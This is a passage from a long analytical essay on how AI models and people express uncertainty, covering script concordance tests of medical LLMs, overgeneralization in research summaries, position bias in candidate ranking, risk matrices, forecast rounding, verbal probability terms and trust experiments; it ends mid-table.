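A checklist also measures how many requirements an answer meets, which differs from how certain the judge is about each one. Suppose each of ten requirements has a 62% chance of being met and the judge always gives the more likely answer. It will write "yes" ten times and report a perfect score, when the expected number is 6.2. Adding up the judge's token probabilities instead of its answers would fix this if those probabilities were calibrated, but the relevance judges' near-constant confidence is a reason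 for doubt. (Researchers have tried a related remedy, scoring from a judge's full probability distribution.)

A buyer estimating whether a supplier will deliver on time could ask whether the goods have left the factory, whether the customs form is complete and whether the last five deliveries came on time. Three yeses are better than one, but the count is not a probability, and a missing customs form might matter more than the other two answers combined. To turn the answers into a probability such as 62%, the buyer would need records showing how many past deliveries with the same answers arrived on time.

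## Tests on diagnosis, research summaries and ranking candidates

A checklist does not show how much each fact should count. For decades, medical schools have used script concordance tests to measure how well people judge this. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes their design in detail. Each question gives a short clinical case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding. The examinee uses a five-point scale to rate how the finding affects the diagnosis.

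*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A 63-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The physician suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day. A rating of −2 means that this finding rules out or almost rules out a stroke, −1 that it makes a stroke less likely, 0 that it makes no difference, +1 that it makes a stroke more likely, and +2 that a stroke is now certain or almost certain.

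A panel of experienced physicians takes the test to set the scoring, because these questions have no official answer. An examinee's credit for a rating is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. If 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, those ratings earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points, and the positive ratings earn nothing.

### Extreme ratings and irrelevant facts

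For *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 of these questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (physicians still training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. The first version tested four models, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%.

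In 2025, the journal NEJM AI published a larger version that tested ten models, all since superseded. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives scores of 67.8% for o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

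The reasoning models used the ends of the scale too often, which McCoy and colleagues describe as "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts". By contrast, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test. This may be because a model can calculate the answer to a LifeEval question, but not how much a vaginal oestrogen cream matters when a stroke is suspected. Still, o3, a reasoning model, had the highest score on the script concordance questions.

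Irrelevant facts caused the models the most trouble. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview-based article in McCoy's university newspaper, The Gateway, reports that about 30% of the questions contained a fact that should not change the diagnosis, and that models treated such facts as significant about 90% of the time. A model that earned nothing on 90% of those questions would lose 27 of the 100 points. Partial credit would reduce the loss, but these mistakes could still explain much of the gap between the models and the experts.

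### Why panel scoring is debatable

o3's 67.8% does not mean that it answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, because the scoring gives partial credit. Nor would an expert score 100%. If $n_a$ of $N$ panel members choose rating $a$, and $n_{\max}$ choose the most popular rating, a randomly chosen member earns on average

$$\frac{\sum_a n_a^2}{N\, n_{\max}}.$$

On a question that splits 15 experts 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 across the five ratings, that is 55/75, or 73%.

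The scoring also ignores how far apart two ratings are. Suppose nine experts choose +1, three choose 0 and three choose +2. An examinee who chooses 0 (no effect) and one who chooses +2 (diagnosis almost certain) both earn 0.33. A model that always gets the direction right but exaggerates would therefore do poorly, and readers could not tell from its score whether it was exaggerating or ignorant.

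In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found that extreme ratings earn less credit on average than ratings near the middle. Their reanalysis of an earlier test showed that an examinee who chose 0 for every question would have outscored most of the real examinees. They concluded that nobody should recommend this kind of scoring.

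That test had only eight panel members, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of at least 15. Always answering 0 scored between 51.7% and 53.2%. This was below the average examinee's score on all three tests, but slightly above the average student's score on one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 52.1% on McCoy's questions is in the same range, although a constant answer might score differently on those questions.

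Another problem is that the scale's inner ratings describe a change in probability ("more likely"), while the outer ones describe the resulting probability ("almost certain"), so an extreme rating doesn't always mean a large change in belief. By Bayes' rule, a finding 20 times as common with a disease as without it raises a 1% chance to only 17%, which calls for a +1. A finding only twice as common with the disease raises a 90% chance to 95%, which arguably calls for a +2.

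Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, objects that the test treats the panel's majority answer as the truth without requiring the panel to justify it. He also doubts that 0, meaning no effect on the diagnosis, is often strictly correct, because a finding can change the probability of a diagnosis by making its rivals more or less likely. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease A, 30% of B and 20% of C. A finding that is equally common with A and B but never occurs with C raises the probability of A to 62.5%, even if a physician sees no connection between the finding and A.

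That is a partial defense of models that rarely answer 0. Rating a nearly irrelevant fact +1 might be a literal reading of the question, while rating it +2 would be a serious error, and the 90% figure does not distinguish between them. The excess of extreme ratings is better evidence of polarization than the scores, because it is a count of the models' answers and does not depend on the credit formula. Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026), in *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, suggest that calibrating the experts on the panels may address some of the test's limitations.

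### Following a patient over time

Researchers can test models without panels by asking the models for probabilities and changing the evidence. In one experiment, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added either repeated findings or clinically irrelevant text to the same cases. Neither addition contained new diagnostic information, but the models' next diagnostic response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

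In 318 cases they also inserted misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis. Final accuracy fell by as much as 26.7 percentage points, and the models still put extra belief in the wrong diagnosis after seeing all the original evidence. This result is harder to interpret than the effect of repeated or irrelevant text, because an ideal diagnostician would ignore such text but should give some weight to a finding that points the wrong way.

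In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used records of real intensive-care patients. They asked models to estimate risk as a patient's condition changed, with or without an earlier estimate in the prompt. When the earlier estimate changed a model's answer, the prediction got worse more often than better.

The models also changed their estimates more when breathing worsened than when it improved by a matched amount. This difference remained, at least for moderate and strong evidence, after Zeng and Zhang corrected for the fact that a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. If a hospital used such a model to monitor patients, the risk estimates might climb quickly when a patient got worse but fall too slowly when the patient improved.

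Another test kept the current evidence fixed and raised the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90%, which raised the models' new estimates by 26.2 points on average. The correct increase depends on what the earlier estimate adds. It would be 80 points if the earlier estimate summarizes facts missing from the current record and the current evidence is neutral, but zero if the record already contains those facts. The prediction errors are therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the size of this shift.

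### Early and late diagnosis

Until tests identify the disease, physicians keep a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Physicians routinely make this kind of graded judgment, but models seem much worse at it than at naming the final diagnosis.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and collected 16,254 responses. The models first received basics such as age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. A model that failed at the differential diagnosis still received the next batch of information. Medical students graded the answers.

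When given all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but at the start of a case every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Grok 4. The last two were among the newest when the researchers submitted the paper but no longer are.

The study's own summary score suggests that grading explains part of this gap. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous questions) on five evenly spaced axes. They then measured the area of the resulting polygon as a share of the largest possible one. If $r_1, \ldots, r_5$ are the accuracies in order around the plot, that share is

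$$\frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}.$$

GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%. A model with 20% accuracy on differentials could score at most 68%, even if it were perfect at everything else, because $(2 \times 0.2 + 3)/5 = 0.68$. To reach 78%, it would need at least 45% on differentials. So the accuracy in the plot and the failure rate above 80% must be measured by different standards.

The most likely explanation is that the plot includes partial credit and the failure rate does not. Suppose a differential has ten parts and a model gets each one right 85% of the time. It would get all ten right in only $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, of cases, but it would get a final diagnosis with one part right in 85%. The gap would be large even though the model was equally accurate on every part. But grading cannot explain the whole gap, since the models were also weakest at differentials and choosing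 tests when Rao and colleagues compared accuracies.

The polygon is also flawed because its area depends on the order of the axes. A model with 50% accuracy in two categories and 100% in the other three scores 65% if the weak categories are on adjacent axes and 60% if they are not.

A study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* (2026) seems to contradict the result about early diagnosis. They gave o1 and two attending physicians information on 76 real emergency patients at successive stages. The table shows how often each put the correct diagnosis first, with figures from allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*.

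| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, with only a nurse's note, the main complaint and vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission to hospital, with full test results | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when information was scarce. The two studies are still compatible, because ranking one disease first is a different task from listing everything a careful physician should consider. A model that quickly settles on the most likely disease could do well at ranking it first but badly at listing the alternatives.

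In a critique that also appeared as an online letter at Science, allenlimd argues that other parts of Brodeur's study reward long lists. One measure gave full credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the differential. The older model o1-preview ranked the correct disease first in 66.3% of cases and included it in its top ten in 81.2%. A question about unexplained weight loss awarded points for 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests. In another case, a plan with more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, earned one of two points for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

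All-or-nothing grading can fail a reasonable differential, and giving credit for any correct item can reward indiscriminate listing. Probabilities would help with both problems. An answer of 60% Crohn's disease, 25% infection and 15% everything else would be more informative than a list of ten names, and a proper scoring rule could grade it without rewarding padding. Brodeur and colleagues also tested probability estimates and found that both models and physicians overestimated the chance of uncommon conditions, which also makes a weak suspicion look stronger than it is.

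How a test defines a complete answer can change how capable a model appears. In *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* (2026), ten models had to recommend a single next step and explain it in at most 50 words. Their answers fully matched the reference in 56.4% of cases under the main scoring rule. The share fell to 45.5% when the researchers also penalized missing details, most of which the prompt had not asked for.

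### Research summaries that drop the limits

A verdict can also be too broad. A trial might show that a drug helped a particular group of patients over 26 weeks, but a summary might report only that the drug works. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models do this in 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

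The researchers checked summaries for three changes. The first was dropping the limits on whom a finding applies to, so that a result about the participants becomes one about patients in general. The second was moving a result from the past tense to the present, so that "coffee did not increase" becomes "coffee does not increase". The third was turning a finding into a recommendation. The researchers called a conclusion generalized if it had at least one of these features. They compared summaries with the original text and did not assess whether the original was justified.

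The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had a generalized conclusion. The accuracy prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | n/a |
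| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | n/a |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most of the errors made conclusions too broad. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted conclusions and narrowed only three broad ones. Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude overgeneralize more. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who cannot stop thinking of a pink elephant once told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

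Some of the study's own conclusions are stronger than its data support. It lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralize and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that do not differ significantly from the abstracts. Their counts were 41 and 40, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.064. McShane and colleagues found the same jump at 0.05 in models. Neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the methods section sets for this analysis.

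Newer models usually produced more generalized summaries of the medical abstracts, but not always. Llama's count rose from 51 to 89 between versions 2 and 3.3, and Claude's rose from 19 to 31 to 40. The count for OpenAI's models rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

To see whether people do the same, the researchers used summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize research for other physicians. These summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they generalized. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the human summaries. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of human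 summaries had generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 62% of the models' summaries did, about two and a half times the human rate.

The comparison was also demanding because experts wrote the human summaries for other experts. The researchers did not test summaries by university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, and did not tell the models who the readers were.

Some of the counted changes would not mislead a reader. For example, one abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is". In a more serious case, an abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the dose and duration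 and adds a claim about safety. The percentages include both kinds of change, so they measure how often models broaden a conclusion but not how often a physician would make a worse decision because of it.

### Choosing between similar candidates

A ranking can hide the same information as a broad summary. If an employer asks a model to choose between two equally good applicants, the model has to name one. The forced-choice experiments give reasons to distrust that answer. In Khan and colleagues' study, models often strongly preferred one of two cover letters even though the letters' separate ratings were near neutral. In Yu and colleagues' study, models often reversed their choice when two passages were swapped.

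Suppose a model gives applicant A an 80% chance of selection when A's application comes first and 30% when it comes second. With greedy decoding, the model will always select whichever applicant comes first. Averaging the log odds from the two orders removes a constant preference for position:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \log\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right) \approx 0.27,$$

which corresponds to a 57% preference for A. An employer who asked once would see a clear winner, although the model's preference between the applicants was slight.

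Repeating the request with the candidates in the same order would not reveal the problem, because greedy decoding would give the same name every time, even if the probabilities were 51% and 49%. Greedy decoding could also multiply a small bias. If 200 recruiters each had a 49% chance of choosing B, B would get about 98 offers, but B would get none if all 200 relied on the same model with the same prompt and order.

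Scores out of 100 can have the opposite problem. Suppose two applicants deserve 82 and 81, and the model's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The weaker applicant will score higher in about 36% of runs, and two runs will rank the applicants in different orders 46% of the time. Averaging 16 runs would put the stronger applicant first about 92% of the time but would not remove a bias that affects every run.

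Allowing ties would be more informative, and models do use them. GPT-4o did so when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral option. Researchers who rank models need ties too. In the colorectal cancer study, the ten models' scores ranged from 49.1% to 63.0%, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, and studies of deployed systems are much scarcer. No real jobs were at stake in Khan's cover letter experiment, and even the tests on real patients' records measured predictions, not the effect on care. McCoy told The Gateway that he next plans to run clinical trials of whether AI improves patients' outcomes. Employers could start with a simpler test by resubmitting old shortlists in a different order and counting how many of the winners change.

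## Studies of people who receive labels, words or numbers

False precision has two forms. One is a firm label that hides doubt, as when a model picks one of two nearly equal applicants. The other is an exact figure that the evidence doesn't support, such as a 62.4% chance of on-time delivery when the file justifies only "somewhat better than even".

A word or a color can hide doubt just as a firm label does, though people who avoid numbers usually worry that an exact figure will seem too precise. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it used words because numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

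### Risk matrices

Many organizations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and damage on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged the use of risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

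In the simplest matrix, both axes run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A hazard above 0.5 on both axes is rated high, a hazard above 0.5 on only one is rated medium, and the rest are rated low.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.051 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.203 |

Hazard B has about four times the expected loss, but a manager who works down the ratings will deal with A first.

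The ratings can even be worse than random when likely hazards tend to be mild. Suppose the probability and loss of every hazard add up to 0.75. A medium hazard then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is below 0.125. A low hazard has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125, which is more than that of any medium hazard.

Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections but still defends risk matrices, partly because they prompt useful discussion and make priorities more consistent. That is a good reason to hold the discussion, but the team could then multiply its two estimates instead of using a matrix. Similarly, anyone who asks a language model to fill in a matrix could ask it for the two estimates instead, which takes no extra effort and avoids this kind of reversal.

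### What rounding cost real forecasters

The earlier arithmetic showed that rounding a calibrated probability to one of five bands does little harm. Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, so the last digits of their probabilities might be noise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether they were, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

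The researchers sorted the percentages into bands, replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. Seven bands correspond to the terms that US intelligence agencies use, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score across questions.

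| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most, although the 562% figure is partly an effect of dividing by very small scores. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that does not happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the 2% to 25% multiplies that score by about 156. On the median question, the superforecasters' loss from rounding to two bands was still large, at 142%.

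The official bands did much less damage than the equal ones because they are narrower near 0% and 100%. "Almost certain", for example, covers only 95% and above. Finer steps at the extremes mattered in practice, as expected from the arithmetic for rare events.

Rounding can also help an overconfident forecaster. When the researchers put all forecasters' most extreme estimates into seven equal bands, the score got worse on average but improved by 0.5% on the median question. Rounding would help some language models much more. In the test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% on most items and was right on 79% of those. Its Brier score on them was 0.21, and replacing each "100%" with "75%" would have lowered it to about 0.17. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's exact figures are worth showing just because a superforecaster's are.

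The study suggests testing whether a figure is too exact by rounding it and checking whether the score gets worse. On average, superforecasters' forecasts had to be rounded to at least 11 or so bands, the widest being about nine points, to stay as accurate. Mark Lowenthal, a scholar who spent decades in US intelligence, had asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from "greater conviction". Superforecasters could just about make that distinction, but 62% and 63% would probably have been interchangeable.

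This ability did not depend on education, numeracy or cognitive style once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill. It was greater among forecasters who had an hour of probability training and among those who worked in teams. The project assigned both at random, so they probably caused the improvement. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real" but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

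The study probably understates how much information is lost by using words instead of numbers. The researchers rounded the numbers themselves and treated each category as its exact midpoint, but a real reader has to guess what a word means.

### How people and models read "likely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their report told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". As Friedman and colleagues recount, the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

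Words can also make strong evidence look weaker than it is, the opposite of polarization. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues published a survey across 24 countries on the terms used in climate assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. People tended to read such terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but their readings were more accurate when the text gave the numerical range beside each term.

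People disagree widely about what probability "possible" conveys. The average answer is about 37%, but many people put it near zero and many others near 50%.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with these human readings. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated "possible" at about 51%, and rated most of the other expressions somewhat higher than people did.

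An earlier comparison found a larger gap between models and people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some words but not others. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that "likely" corresponded to 80% for chatbots and 65% for people. In Petridis's data, the models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" together exceeded the human ones by 10.7 points, or about five points per word. The newer models may be closer to people, or the two comparisons may have used different human data.

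Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may imagine a lower risk than the model's estimate. This assumes that the model has a numerical estimate and chooses a word to match it. To check whether models use words consistently, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word represents. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than that, so someone reading "unlikely" from one of them would learn little about its estimate.

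Even when a model uses a word for uncertainty consistently, the word can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions using expressions of uncertainty, then converted the expressions to numbers using a table of how people interpret them. The resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school arithmetic, where the scores separated them worse than chance.

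*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that eight of ten models interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people do. But they were far more likely than people to let their own knowledge of whether a statement was true affect their reading of how sure the speaker was. A model summarizing another model's cautious report could therefore make "probably" stronger or weaker depending on its own knowledge of the subject.

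### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Many communicators leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In the first, one group read that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" instead of the range. Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

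| What participants saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the source, but the warning lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. In the fifth experiment, readers of a live BBC News article noticed a range around the unemployment rate, but the range did not significantly change their trust in the number or the statisticians.

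These results should reassure statistical offices, but they do not show that readers used the ranges well. In one experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. In another, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" barely affected trust, while adding "±99,000", which gives the same information, lowered it by about half a point. The "±" format did not significantly lower trust in a later experiment about migration, so the difference between formats may not be reliable. Readers who trust the 116,000 just as much after seeing such a wide range have probably not taken in the range.

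The verbal warning may have done more damage because readers can't tell from "somewhat higher or lower" how large the error could be, whereas a narrow range shows them that the figure is nearly right. But the experiments covered official statistics about the past or present, and people may react differently to a chatbot's forecast.

### What users infer from a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users normally have only the text of an answer to judge it by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge answers this way in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Participants read a question and an explained answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all now old models, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

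People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, which means that readers didn't get much of the available information about which answers to doubt.

The researchers then had the models open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Both this wording and the length of the explanation strongly affected participants' confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A developer who adds a hedge but also lengthens the explanation could therefore cancel out part of the hedge's effect.

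Finally, Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the hedge matched the model's token probability. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. Participants had agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%.

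A person who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which of the other three options is correct. The participants could not act on doubt in the usual ways, by looking something up, calling an expert or ordering a reserve. The experiment therefore shows that knowing better when to trust an answer may not improve a decision when the person has no useful alternative.

In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues found that participants were less likely to agree with an AI search engine's answers to medical questions, and more accurate overall, when the answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

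### Plain answers, probabilities and explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several forms of AI advice. In one trial, 100 people solved visual puzzles, either alone or with an AI that was right 60% of the time. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was also right 60% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its probability for every option or an explanation.

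| What participants saw | Accuracy on logic questions | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Probabilities made people more willing to reject the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI's explanations helped most, probably because a reader can check reasoning step by step, unlike a percentage. Each group had only 20 people, so small differences between groups mean little.

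People who worked alone got 24.6% of the visual puzzles right, and those with AI advice got 53.5% to 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities scored highest and rated its advice most trustworthy on average, but neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly between the forms of advice.

The probabilities contained information that people failed to use. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and had otherwise kept the participant's own answer. They devised this rule after the trial, so it might do less well on new puzzles. The trials did not test showing people a set of plausible options, such as "A or C", which could express doubt without requiring them to interpret percentages.

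Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller study of 27 people, in which seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8% without making people more confident. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. On the logic questions, however, explanations improved both accuracy and users' ratings, so a favorable rating alone can't show whether an explanation helps.

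Other research supports measuring trust and decisions separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated the same advice less favorably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. They reported similar confidence and reliance on the AI whether they received an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation.

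In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI told people only which of two answers was "more likely". A person who doesn't know the AI's accuracy can't tell from this whether to switch answers. Suppose a person gives one answer a 30% chance and the AI then says that answer is more likely. If the AI is right 75% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 56%, which is enough to justify switching to it. If the AI is right 55% of the time, the chance rises only to 34%, and the other answer is still the better choice.

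Precise numbers can affect decisions in a useful way. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, expressing their estimates as numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

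### When a plain recommendation is enough

Some readers would do better to follow advice than to judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Let $x$ be how often people followed it when it was right and $y$ how often they overrode it when it was wrong. Their accuracy was then

$$0.75x + 0.25y.$$

Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw only an overall recommendation were right 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations, were right 66.9%. To beat 75%, participants had to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they overrode right advice. They fell well short of that, and across the experiment an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

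The extra detail helped because people followed the advice more often, not because they got better at spotting mistakes. So the experiment supports telling such readers to follow the AI, but it does not show that they do better with only a recommendation, since the group that received only a recommendation had the lowest accuracy. Similarly, on the logic questions, always following ChatGPT-5 would have scored 60%, better than every group except the one that saw its explanations.

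A plain recommendation therefore makes sense when the model is more reliable than the reader and the reader has no further evidence to add. It works less well for people who know something the model doesn't. For example, a buyer who has just spoken to the supplier needs the model's probability so they can combine it with what the supplier said.

These trials also counted every error equally, so they could not measure how much a probability helps readers for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other, such as the hospital in the earlier example.

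## Trials of methods for obtaining graded judgments

The hospital can usefully compare the model's probability with its own threshold only if that probability is reliable. The methods available for getting a reliable probability depend on a person's access to the model. Anyone can change a prompt, some interfaces also return token probabilities, and anyone with the model's weights can retrain it.

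### A probability for every option

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three prompts. The first asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it. The second asks for the two best guesses, with a probability for each. The third asks for every possible answer, with probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable one counts as the model's answer. If a question has no fixed list of options, the third prompt adds "None of the above" to cover any answers the model leaves out.

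The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced. Its accuracy hardly changed between prompts.

| Prompt | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, open questions | AUROC, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
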